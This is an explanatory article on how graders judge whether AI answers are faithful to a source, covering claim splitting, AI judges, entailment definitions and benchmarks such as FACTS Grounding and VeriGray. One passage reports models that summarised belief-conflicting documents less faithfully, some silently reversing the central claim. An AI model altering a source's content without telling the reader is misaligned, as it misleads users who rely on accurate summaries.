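# Faithful Inference and Fabrication in Grading AI Answers

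## How a grader checks an answer against its source

People often ask AI models to answer from a supplied text, called the source. A model may summarise the minutes of a meeting, answer a customer's question from a company manual, or write a reply from passages that a search tool has fetched, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. An answer is faithful when the source supports what it states. Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination" for material that a model adds without such support.

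A human or automated grader reads the answer next to the source, decides which statements the source supports, and turns those decisions into a score. Researchers use these scores to rank models, and developers can also train models on them. Grading requires judgment because an ordinary answer contains many conclusions that the source doesn't state but a reader might draw from it, and careful readers disagree about which of them the source supports.

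### From answer to score

A grader usually splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with the source, and combines the verdicts. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust an AI grader's verdicts, calls these steps claim extraction, per-claim adjudication and aggregation.

Splitting an answer into claims matters because a single sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of answers about places, gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims. A source could confirm the population figure but contain nothing about transit.

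AI models are good at splitting an answer into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were true to the answer they came from, and only three claims were missing. Splitting still involves some judgment, however. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system for answering from conflicting documents, uses a splitting prompt that instructs the model to leave out hedges, so a conclusion presented as only probable in the answer can reach the next step as a flat assertion.

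When graders compare a claim with the source, they commonly choose between three labels: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark of answers to questions about long documents, explains the labels to its AI graders with a simple example. The source says that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" contradicts it. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, because the source does not mention prices. "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support, because it asserts nothing.

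What remains is arithmetic, and there are two common ways to do it. Min and colleagues take the share of claims that the source supports. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in an answer $y$, and $C$ is the source, the answer scores

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

and a model's score is the average of $f$ over the prompts that it does not decline to answer. The alternative is to take the lowest verdict instead of the average, so that one rejected claim sinks the whole answer. FACTS Grounding works this way. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass, averaged over several AI graders. The two methods can give very different results: Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe a three-sentence summary with one bad sentence, which scores 0.67 by the average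 and 0 by the minimum.

There are three kinds of grader. Human annotators read the source and the answer and mark whatever lacks support. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier is a model trained only to estimate whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given the source and a claim, it accepts the claim if the probability of entailment exceeds a threshold such as one half. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the answer and written instructions, and returns its verdicts as text.

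AI judges are far cheaper than people, and public leaderboards now depend on them, but their verdicts often differ from people's. The current version of FACTS Grounding, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 answers that people had also rated, these two judges matched the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time. People had passed about 79% of those answers, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often, while catching no errors at all. (The developers picked their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad answers, which is the sensible choice here.)

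### Faithful and factual

A claim is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not the source supports it. It can therefore be factual without being faithful to the source, or faithful without being factual.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the race in 2016. The year was correct, but the article did not contain it, so the addition was factual but not faithful. The journalist's own summary also included the year. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions, but they favoured accepting them when they improve the summary. They also found that over 90% of the information that models of the time added from outside the source was wrong.

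An answer can also be faithful to its source but false. If a document says that two and two make five, a faithful summary reports five. Many tasks need this kind of faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that extracts clinical notes, which should keep the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Every aligned model they tested summarised the conflicting version less faithfully, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points, and some reversed the claim without telling the reader.

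Graders also confuse faithfulness with factual correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both precisely. Let $R$ be the reference text, $R \models c$ mean that it gives sufficient evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ mean that it contradicts $c$. A faithfulness grader flags an answer if it contains any claim for which $R \not\models c$. A factual-correctness grader flags it only if $R \models \neg c$ for some claim, or if some specific, checkable claim is false. The two graders reach the same verdict on most answers, but only the faithfulness grader flags a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference.

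That case was very common in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues. They took 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, where the reference is only a few words long, and had a human annotator label them for factual correctness. Then they gave the same answers to AI judges. When told to check for faithfulness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by one small model, Mistral-7B, that the annotator had passed. When only the instructions were changed, to ask for factual correctness, it flagged 40 of them. Valjakka and colleagues do not conclude that faithfulness is the wrong thing to measure. It is often the right thing when the task is to answer from a document, and a claim the document doesn't support then fails even if it is true. Some graders record both properties. In the benchmark of answers about places, they judge whether each claim could have come from the source and,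 separately, whether it is correct.

### Greg, Betsy and Johnny

The harder disagreements are about what it takes for a source to support a claim. A short chat from the *SAMSum Corpus* (2019) shows the difficulty. Bogdan Gliwa and colleagues built the corpus from everyday chats that linguists made up, each with a summary.

Greg greets Betsy with "Hi, honey" and tells her that he needs to stay after hours. "Again?" she replies. He apologises, and she asks, "What about Johnny?" Greg asks whether she could pick Johnny up, and she answers twice, "What if I can't?" When he presses her, she says that she has to work long hours today too, and adds, "Tuesdays are your days in the kindergarten." Greg promises to see what he can do. Betsy tells him he had better think of something, and the conversation ends with him telling her to stop it.

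According to the summary in the corpus, Greg and Betsy both have a lot of work and cannot pick up Johnny from kindergarten, it is Greg's turn, and he will look for a solution. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) includes a similar summary by OpenAI's GPT-4, except that GPT-4 calls the boy "their son Johnny", although nobody in the conversation says he is their son.

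Calling this an error is easy to defend. Johnny could be Greg's child from an earlier marriage, or a nephew who lives with the couple, and every message would read the same. The conversation makes the claim likely but doesn't establish it, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the claim is a guess. Such guesses can also do harm. Ferracane and colleagues compare this case with one in which a model infers from a doctor and patient's conversation about blood sugar that the patient has diabetes. The inference is similar, but a mistake could put a wrong diagnosis in the patient's medical record.

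Calling the inference good reading is just as easy to defend. Greg and Betsy split the kindergarten run by day of the week, he calls her "honey", and neither has to explain who Johnny is. Ferracane and colleagues appeal here to the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Two parents have no need to tell each other that Johnny is their son. If the claim is true, we would expect the conversation to leave it out, so its absence is very little evidence against it.

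The human summary also contains inferences. Nobody in the messages states that Johnny is at the kindergarten or that today is Tuesday. The reader infers both from Betsy's complaint, and hardly anyone would object. So a grader who rejects "their son" just because no message contains it must also reject "from the kindergarten". The grader can't settle the question by checking the facts, because linguists invented these people. Written instructions don't necessarily settle it either. Ferracane and colleagues told their annotators to mark additions that depend on outside facts or deductions, but not common knowledge or anything that counts as "a logical inference". An annotator could follow that rule and either mark "their son" or leave it unmarked.

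### The line and the penalty

Graders differ in how much inference they accept as support. The FACTS Grounding team allows little. Their prompt for two of their three original judges tells the model to "be very strict", to look for straightforward and indisputable evidence, and to use world knowledge only when it is "truly trivial". *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning over a set of passages, is more lenient. It also counts a step as faithful if it is a valid deduction from the passages, such as one that combines facts from two of them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) likewise has a category for claims that the source supports only implicitly. "Their son" would probably fail under a rule that requires valid deduction, because the messages do not rule out the nephew. To pass it, a grader would have to accept strong probability as support.

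Min and colleagues avoided the problem by basing their score on the assumption that whether a source supports a claim is "undebatable". They tested it on biographies because most claims in a biography fit that assumption. It is fair for a date of birth but fails in Johnny's case.

The penalty is how much a rejected claim lowers the score, which is separate from where the grader draws the line between accepting and rejecting claims. GPT-4's summary contains about seven claims when split by hand. Suppose a grader rejects only the one about the son. If the score is the share of supported claims, the summary gets six sevenths, or 0.86. If one rejection fails the whole answer, it gets 0, even though the grader rejected the same claim. A more lenient grader who accepts the claim about the son would give the summary full marks under either rule.

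Writers use "strict" both for where a grader draws the line between inference and fabrication and for how it penalizes answers that cross it. The FACTS Grounding prompt uses the word in the first sense. Zhang and colleagues use it in the second, for the all-or-nothing way of combining verdicts. A benchmark can be strict in one respect and lenient in the other, so a reader who learns only that its grading is "strict" does not know which behaviour it discourages.

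Annotators also may not apply the penalty that a benchmark specifies. Many benchmarks define a faithful summary as one with no unsupported sentences, but ask annotators for just one label per summary. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the annotators had followed this definition. They had five AI judges rate every sentence in four such benchmarks, then compared the human label for each summary with the average and the minimum of each judge's ratings. The human labels tracked the average more closely than the minimum for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that annotators had labeled faithful, and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. It seems that people often accept a summary with one unfaithful sentence if the rest is good.

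Johnny's case raises the questions of when a conclusion stops being something the source supports and becomes something the model made up, and how drawing that line in different places affects what models learn. A model that loses marks for "their son" might learn to write only "Johnny", to hedge, or to copy the messages almost word for word. If it gains marks for the phrase, it might learn to state later guesses just as confidently, including the one about diabetes.

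## When a text supports a claim it does not state

Logic has an exact definition of support. One text entails another if the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Researchers usually call the source the text or premise, $T$, and the claim the hypothesis, $H$. If $W$ is the set of all possible worlds, then

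$$T \models H \iff \text{for every } w \in W, \text{ if } T \text{ is true in } w \text{, so is } H$$

"Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John", because murdering someone means killing them. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, use this pair to show that a grader cannot test for entailment by matching words. Negation reverses the entailment, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but not vice versa. Dropping an adjective is safe in some sentences but not in others, since a clever spy is a spy but an alleged spy may not be one.

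A grader who applied this definition would reject many inferences that readers accept. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives several counterexamples. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could have belonged to another country, and a report that most passengers survived a crash does not entail that some died.

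The definition is also too broad in places. A contradiction is true in no possible world, so it entails everything. By this definition, a document that gave two different dates for the same event would support any claim. The axioms of set theory entail that every whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes, but someone who looked that up and found only the axioms would not think the page had answered the question. These problems seldom arise with answers to ordinary questions, so the definition's narrowness matters more.

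"Their son" fails the logical test because Johnny could be a nephew. But the summary in the corpus fails it too, because the messages do not strictly entail that Johnny is at the kindergarten.

### What a typical reader would infer

Most researchers have used a looser definition, which comes from a contest. In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) asked teams to build programs that decide whether one short text follows from another. They had practical software in mind, such as systems that answer questions from news articles, so they defined entailment by what a reader would infer rather than by possible worlds. A text T entails a hypothesis H if, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true", assuming the reader has a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing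 Textual Entailment Challenge* still used this definition.

One of the contest's examples mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues count this as entailed, although they point out that he could in theory have been badly wounded in 1993 and died the next year. They also accept the hypothesis that Yemen's national language is Arabic, based on a sentence that only describes the country as an Arab and Islamic state.

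"Their son" probably passes this test, because most people who read the chat would take Greg and Betsy for Johnny's parents. But the verdict depends on how one reads "most likely", "typically" and "common background knowledge" in the definition, and each leaves a lot open.

The definition gives no probability threshold for "most likely". The instructions told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable, and to avoid writing examples whose probability was positive but not clearly very high. Dagan and colleagues then discarded the 20% of pairs on which two annotators disagreed, and one organiser removed another 13% that looked controversial. That was reasonable for a contest, which needs answers that everyone accepts, but it meant they never had to settle how the definition applied to doubtful cases. A grader cannot discard a doubtful claim that appears in an answer and has to give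 a verdict on it.

High probability might also be the wrong requirement. Suppose a text states that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. He almost certainly lost, but Korman and colleagues argue that the text does not support the claim that he lost. Someone wins the raffle, and nothing in the text suggests that it isn't John. This is a serious problem for any attempt to fix the definition by choosing a threshold. John's chance of losing is probably higher than the chance that the cardinal died in 1993, so any threshold low enough to include the claim about the cardinal would also include the claim that John lost.

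Korman and colleagues therefore drop the reference to probability. Their definition requires that a typical reader be justified in inferring $H$ itself, not just that $H$ is probable. They also replace Dagan and colleagues' "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring", because readers never think of most of the conclusions they could justifiably draw. For example, "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports the claim that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, though hardly any reader would think of it. This change suits grading well, because a grader is given the claim and only has to decide whether the source justifies it.

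The difficulty is now deciding what counts as "justified", and whether Johnny's case is more like the cardinal or the raffle ticket. The chat contains specific evidence that he is the couple's son, such as the way they divide up the week. But this evidence points to a son largely because most couples who share a kindergarten run are the child's parents, a generalization that would still hold if this couple were looking after a nephew. The cardinal seems the closer comparison, since the reader has more to go on than bare odds, but a grader could favor the raffle comparison without having misread anything.

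The word "typically" doesn't specify which readers count. A New Zealander can infer from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that he is from New Zealand, but most other people can't, because they have never heard of the city. Chemists know that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate and FeSO₄·7H₂O are the same compound, but a general reader does not. Korman and colleagues conclude that support is relative to a group of readers. A grader therefore has to know who the answer is for.

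Dagan and colleagues let their annotators assume "common background knowledge", such as that a company has a chief executive and that the chief executive is an employee, but not that Yahoo bought Overture for 1.63 billion dollars. Most of what people know lies between these two examples, and the annotators labeled it inconsistently. Zaenen and colleagues noticed that the annotators expected a reader of an article on mad cow disease to know what BSE stands for, but did not expect a reader of a sentence about Nirvana's singer to know that "Teen Spirit" is short for "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

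### What the author is committed to

Zaenen and colleagues thought the contest needed a list of permitted inferences. They proposed asking what an author can be held responsible for, given the words on the page. An author is responsible for what the text asserts and for what follows from those assertions because of what the words mean, as "she was killed" follows from "she was murdered." They also included presupposition and implicature, two kinds of inference that linguists had studied for decades.

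A presupposition is something a writer takes for granted in using a sentence. *Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006) gives the example "Ed forgot that the door was closed", which commits its author to the door having been closed. The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Ed did not forget that the door was closed" and "Did Ed forget that the door was closed?" carry the same commitment. Ordinary entailments do not survive these changes. "Ed forgot to close the door" entails that he didn't close it, but "Ed did not forget to close the door" implies that he did.

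Zaenen and colleagues list "again" among the words that carry such commitments. When Betsy asks "Again?", she takes for granted that Greg has stayed late before. A summary could report this as a fact about Greg even though neither of them asserts it.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys that is not part of the literal meaning of the words. The term is Grice's, and it rests on his assumption that speakers cooperate. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, because a cooperative author who knew that all had died would have said so. An author can take back an implicature without contradiction, but not an entailment, so this serves as a test. Here the author could add "In fact we fear that all of them are dead" without contradiction.

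In Greg and Betsy's chat, Betsy asks, "What if I can't?" Greg understands her to mean that she can't or won't, and the summary in the corpus says outright that she cannot. Her question implies this but doesn't entail it, since she could have gone on to say that she would ask her boss. A grader who rejected every such implicature would have to reject the summary's main point.

Zaenen and colleagues accepted presuppositions and those implicatures that usually go with a certain wording, such as the step from "some" to "not all". They excluded implicatures that depend on the situation, because the contest gave too little context to judge them. An example is the conclusion a reader draws from a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting. (Betsy's reply also depends on its situation, but a grader who has the whole conversation can see what she means.) Zaenen and colleagues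 also accepted general knowledge that is widely shared and stable, such as the calendar or the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq.

"Their son" does not fit anywhere on this list. Nothing Greg or Betsy says entails or presupposes it. It isn't an implicature either, because neither of them is trying to convey it. Grice's principle explains why two parents would leave it out, but leaving out what both people know is different from implying it. The reader infers "son" from a generalisation about families, which is much less secure than the location of Baghdad. A grader working from this list would therefore reject "their son" but accept that Greg has stayed late before. If the grader had the conversation, they could also accept that Betsy can't do the pick-up.

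### Written rules or natural judgment

Part of the case for a list came from labels in the contest's answer key that Zaenen and colleagues thought were wrong. In one pair, the text said that green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain, and the annotators accepted that a green card is now difficult to get, though something that is getting harder may still be easy. In another, a statement attributed to al Qaida claimed that the group had kidnapped an American, and the annotators accepted the kidnapping as fact. A reporter who attributes a claim to someone else is responsible only for whether the claim was made.

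In 2006, Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, argued against prescribing which inferences a context permits, according to *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019). He wanted annotation tasks that come naturally to people without training. He thought language technology should model the inferences people make in practical settings, which include implicatures as well as entailments.

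A list of permitted inferences makes verdicts easier to explain. If two graders disagree about Betsy's reply, they can find out that one accepts implicatures and the other doesn't, and whoever wrote the rules can settle the question. But applying such rules takes expertise, which limits how much data people can produce. In the 1990s, linguists hand-wrote a test suite called FraCas, sorted by phenomena such as plurals, comparatives and temporal reference. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, puts its size at about 350 examples, too few to train a modern classifier.

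Rules also leave some cases undecided. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019), Kalouli, Buis and colleagues gave 12 graduate students detailed guidelines, with examples and remarks on known difficulties, and asked them to justify their labels. Agreement was still only about 73%. For one pair, the students had to decide whether "A man is talking on the phone" entails "A man is making a phone call". One student said it does. Another called the pair neutral because the man may not have started the call, and a third called it a contradiction, reasoning that making a call rules out talking on the phone. Kalouli and colleagues wonder whether guidelines could ever define common sense exactly enough to settle such cases.

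Natural judgment avoids much of this work. Untrained people can label hundreds of thousands of pairs, and their labels reflect how ordinary readers understand a text, which is often what the designer of a summariser cares about. But nobody can say precisely what a label means. One annotator may have asked whether the claim must be true and another whether it probably is, and the recorded answer does not show which. A developer who thinks a verdict is wrong has no rule to check it against. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the choice as one between a precise definition that may be impractical and an organic one that may be ill-defined.

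Researchers never formally settled the question, but the datasets followed Manning's approach. The two best known are the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and its successor, MultiNLI (MNLI). For SNLI, as Poliak describes, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. Other workers then checked the pairs in the development and test sets, and the majority decided the label. MNLI used the same method with a wider range of texts, including letters, fiction and telephone conversations. The name of the task also changed, from recognising textual entailment to natural language inference. Both sides preferred "inference" because the task had moved so far from entailment in the logician's sense.

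Under Manning's approach, we can't know in advance whether the chat supports "their son". Someone would have to show the chat to several readers and ask them, and they might well disagree.

### Explicit and implied entailment

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, found that datasets relying on natural judgment contain few conclusions that people draw by reading between the lines, although many might be expected. They first divided entailment into explicit and implied. An explicit entailment follows directly from the wording and grammar, for example through a synonym or by working out whom a pronoun refers to. An implied entailment requires a further step, which may involve logic, world knowledge, conversational pragmatics or figurative language.

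In their opening example, a researcher called Kim read some peer reviews and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake". The text explicitly entails that Kim read the reviews. It implies that he found them unpleasant, that he did eat cheesecake, and that he ate more of it than people usually do. In another example, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." This explicitly entails that Sophie claims to be too tired, and implies that she would prefer not to go.

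A third example shows all the labels. Alex forgets to bring a bag to the grocery store, curses himself, and tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. The claim that he needs to buy a bag is explicit, and the claim that the store doesn't give bags away is implied. The claim that the cashier is middle-aged is neutral, and the claim that Alex remembered his bag is a contradiction.

Havaldar and colleagues keep the usual condition that an entailed claim must be definitely correct, given the text, but their examples are less strict. The store might have free bags that Alex doesn't know about, and Sophie might badly want to go to the party but be too tired. By the definition, "their son" is neutral, since Johnny could be a nephew. By the standard of the examples, it is an implied entailment, because inferring a son from the kindergarten run is about as safe as inferring the store's policy on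 bags from Alex's purchase.

The division is still useful to a grader because it separates how much interpretation a claim requires from whether to accept it. Someone grading summaries could label a claim "implied" and let the people who use the summaries decide whether implied claims should pass.

To measure how often existing datasets include such cases, Havaldar and colleagues built the Implied NLI dataset (INLI), which has 10,000 premises and 40,000 hypotheses. They started from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms, and had Google's Gemini-Pro turn each item into a short scene with an implied conclusion. The model then rewrote that conclusion into an explicit, a neutral and a contradictory version. They trained a classifier on INLI to tell implied entailments from explicit ones, and ran it on the entailments in four widely used NLI datasets: SNLI, MNLI, Adversarial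 NLI (ANLI) and WANLI. ANLI's makers designed it to defeat existing models, while crowd workers and an AI model produced WANLI together.

They also ran the test in the other direction, by training a language model, T5-XXL, on each of the four datasets and measuring how many of the entailments in INLI it recognised.

| Dataset | Share of its entailments that are implied | Accuracy on implied entailments in INLI | Accuracy on explicit entailments in INLI |
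|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| MNLI | 3.7% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The shares in the first column are estimates. People who checked the classifier's output on these datasets agreed with 92% of it, so a figure as small as 3.7% could be far from the true value. But explicit entailments would still be a large majority even if we allowed generously for error.

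The way crowd workers produced the data probably explains much of this. A worker asked to write something that follows from a caption will usually play it safe and reword part of the caption. In one SNLI example that Poliak reproduces, a woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. The entailed sentence is that a woman is on the phone, while "A woman is walking her dog" is labeled neutral.

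### Why a trained classifier is strict by default

An NLI classifier estimates the probability of entailment based on its training examples. If nearly all the entailed examples were restatements, and sentences that added a plausible detail were labeled neutral, the classifier learns to accept restatements and reject plausible details. "Their son" is like the example of the woman's dog, because both hypotheses add a relationship that the text makes plausible but doesn't state. The SNLI training data includes many such sentences labeled neutral.

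The model trained on MNLI missed 47% of the implied entailments and 3.5% of the explicit ones. Suppose it grades an answer with eight explicit claims and two implied ones, all of which deserve to pass. If the score is the share of claims accepted, the answer's expected score is about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for an answer with ten explicit claims. The gap is far wider if a single rejection fails the whole answer. If errors are independent, the answer with two implied claims passes about 21% of the time and the fully explicit one about 70%.

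Whether the shortage of implied examples causes the strictness is less certain. ANLI has the largest share of them, and the model trained on it did best on implied entailments, which fits that explanation. But SNLI has more than twice MNLI's share, and the model trained on SNLI did slightly worse than the one trained on MNLI. The kind of implied entailment in the training data, or the kind of sentence that workers wrote as neutral, may matter as much as the number of implied examples.

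Some of the misses may also be defensible. In one INLI item, Jeanette has tried many times to settle a noise problem with her neighbor and reluctantly files a complaint with the homeowners association. The implied entailment is that she thinks bad neighbors should be held accountable for their disruptive behavior, but she may only want to sleep. A grader who followed Zaenen and colleagues would have good reason to reject the claim, and the test would count that as an error. The accuracy of 0.50 on implied entailments therefore depends partly on how generously Havaldar and colleagues decided what counts as implied.

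That would not explain the whole gap. The gap is at least 27 percentage points in all four datasets, and many INLI items are as easy as Sophie's refusal. Models also recognised implied entailments much better after training on INLI, including in datasets and subject areas they had not trained on.

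## Claims that need outside facts or educated guesses

An implied entailment needs a further step of reasoning, which sometimes depends on a fact the source leaves out. Suppose an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary's claim is knowledge-dependent because it follows from the article only with an established outside fact, that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. A reader who doesn't know this can look it up.

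The claim "their son" is a circumstantial inference, which means that hints in Greg and Betsy's messages make it probable but don't establish it. No reference work lists their children, and no general fact about families would turn those hints into proof.

Graders often put both kinds of claim under a heading such as "common sense" or "world knowledge", but they require different decisions. A grader judging the green jacket example has to decide whose knowledge counts. In the Johnny example, the question is whether a probable conclusion is ever enough and, if so, how probable it must be.

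### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential test of whether a source supports a statement in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement $s$, read at a given time, is attributable to a source $P$ if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to $P$, $s$" with a chosen level of confidence.

The grader must first work out what the statement means in its context. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and a model answers "he was 25 years old", the statement to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues had their raters do this before seeing the source, because people who can see the source tend to forgive an unclear answer.

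The test allows some inference. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 doesn't state his age, but Rashkin and colleagues accept that he was 25 "according to" the passage. In a harder example they made up, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the versions shown in cinemas. Rashkin and colleagues present this as a difficulty and don't say whether the claim passes the test.

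Rashkin and colleagues describe the generic hearer as an idealisation. In practice, they took the majority verdict of five raters, and they acknowledge that raters differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test. They also leave the "chosen level of confidence" for others to set. They state plainly that their framework sets no policy on how much inference to accept, and that its users must decide.

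The raters still agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.79 on the four datasets. Many of the remaining disputes were about small gaps in knowledge. One answer named Ann Veneman, while the document mentioned only "Veneman" and "she", and three of the five raters rejected it. Rashkin and colleagues eventually wrote rules for such cases, such as whether a surname is enough to identify someone. Raters could also set aside any source that took expert knowledge to understand, so some of the hardest cases may not have received a full set of verdicts.

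The test gives no clear answer for "their son". "According to the messages, Johnny is their son" sounds slightly off, because the messages don't cover how he is related to Greg and Betsy. But raters were also told to think like a journalist and consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation. Greg and Betsy would presumably agree if Johnny is their son and object if he is their nephew, and the rater cannot find out which he is.

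### Green jackets

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues object that real hearers differ in what they know. A golf fan will consider the claim about Nicklaus fully supported, while someone who has never watched golf will find nothing in the article about winning the Masters, though neither has misread anything. If the instructions don't specify how much outside knowledge to use, the label depends on who grades the sentence.

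Rashkin and colleagues had annotators in Hyderabad read a journalist's summary about a Swedish football club whose kit man had stood in as goalkeeper and "kept a clean sheet". The annotators rated the summary impossible to understand. Rashkin and colleagues remark that the rating could depend on how well an annotator knows the subject.

Korman and colleagues had accepted that support is relative to a group of readers. Ding and colleagues try to avoid this by giving claims that need outside facts a label of their own. Let $D$ be the source document, $s$ a sentence in the answer, and $E$ knowledge about the world. $E$ excludes knowledge of language, including pragmatics, which Ding and colleagues treat as part of reading any document. They define five main labels:

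| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | $D \models s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ |
| Implicitly-Supported | $D \models s$, but $s$ is not Explicitly-Supported |
| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ |
| Out-Dependent | $D \not\models s$, but $E \cup D \models s$ |
| Fabricated | $D \not\models s$, $D \not\models \neg s$, and $E \cup D \not\models s$ |

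A sixth label, No-Fact, is for sentences that assert nothing. A seventh, Ambiguous, is for sentences whose label depends on how they are read. An example is one summary's claim that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is when the protests happened, but not if it is when the factory moved.

The definitions assume that $D$ and $E$ do not conflict. Otherwise, if an article got Nicklaus's number of wins wrong, the article and the true figure together would entail any sentence.

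The claim that Nicklaus won six Masters is Out-Dependent because the article entails it only when combined with the fact about the jacket. To apply the label, two annotators searched the web and had to cite a reliable page that supplied the missing fact. Someone who knows nothing about golf can therefore reach the same label as a fan. The fan may find it harder, because they may not notice that the article never explains what a green jacket means.

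Ding and colleagues used this scheme to build a benchmark called VeriGray. It contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, some written by models that were new in 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The annotators found that the source supported 76% of the sentences, 63% explicitly and 13% implicitly. Another 14% were unfaithful, most of them Fabricated, and about 8% were Out-Dependent. Fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

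About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 15% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. A grader who also rejected the second group would report a failure rate of about 21% instead of 6%. The treatment of doubtful sentences can therefore add more to GPT-5's failure rate than its clearly unfaithful sentences do.

When Ding and colleagues gave several AI models the definitions and asked them to label the sentences, the models missed most of the Out-Dependent ones and usually called them faithful. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models use knowledge from their training without identifying it as outside knowledge. When GPT-5 had the web pages that the annotators had saved, its Out-Dependent labels were correct more often, but it didn't find a larger share of the Out-Dependent sentences.

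### What counts as an outside fact

The definition of Out-Dependent is broader than the green jacket example suggests. Adding premises never removes a logical consequence, so if $E$ entails a sentence by itself, $E$ and $D$ together entail it too. Any true statement that someone can look up is therefore Out-Dependent if the source doesn't entail it, even if it has nothing to do with the source.

*When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (Tay, 2025), a blog post about tools that answer from academic papers, describes a source that gives the Eiffel Tower's completion date (1889) and height (330 metres), and an answer that adds that the tower is in Paris. The source supplies only the topic of this claim. Journalists also add outside facts. In one news summary that Rashkin and colleagues examined, the writer mentioned that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league. The article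 had left this out, presumably because sports readers would already know it.

A developer might well want to treat these additions differently from the green jacket, because the claim about Nicklaus interprets something in the article, while the claim about Paris only adds to the passage. But the formal definition cannot separate them. Requiring that $E$ not entail the claim by itself would not help, because Nicklaus's six wins are an established fact and his case would fail the requirement too. A grader would have to record which outside fact the reader needs and check whether the source supplies the rest of the support for the claim. The web pages that VeriGray's annotators cited would be a good start.

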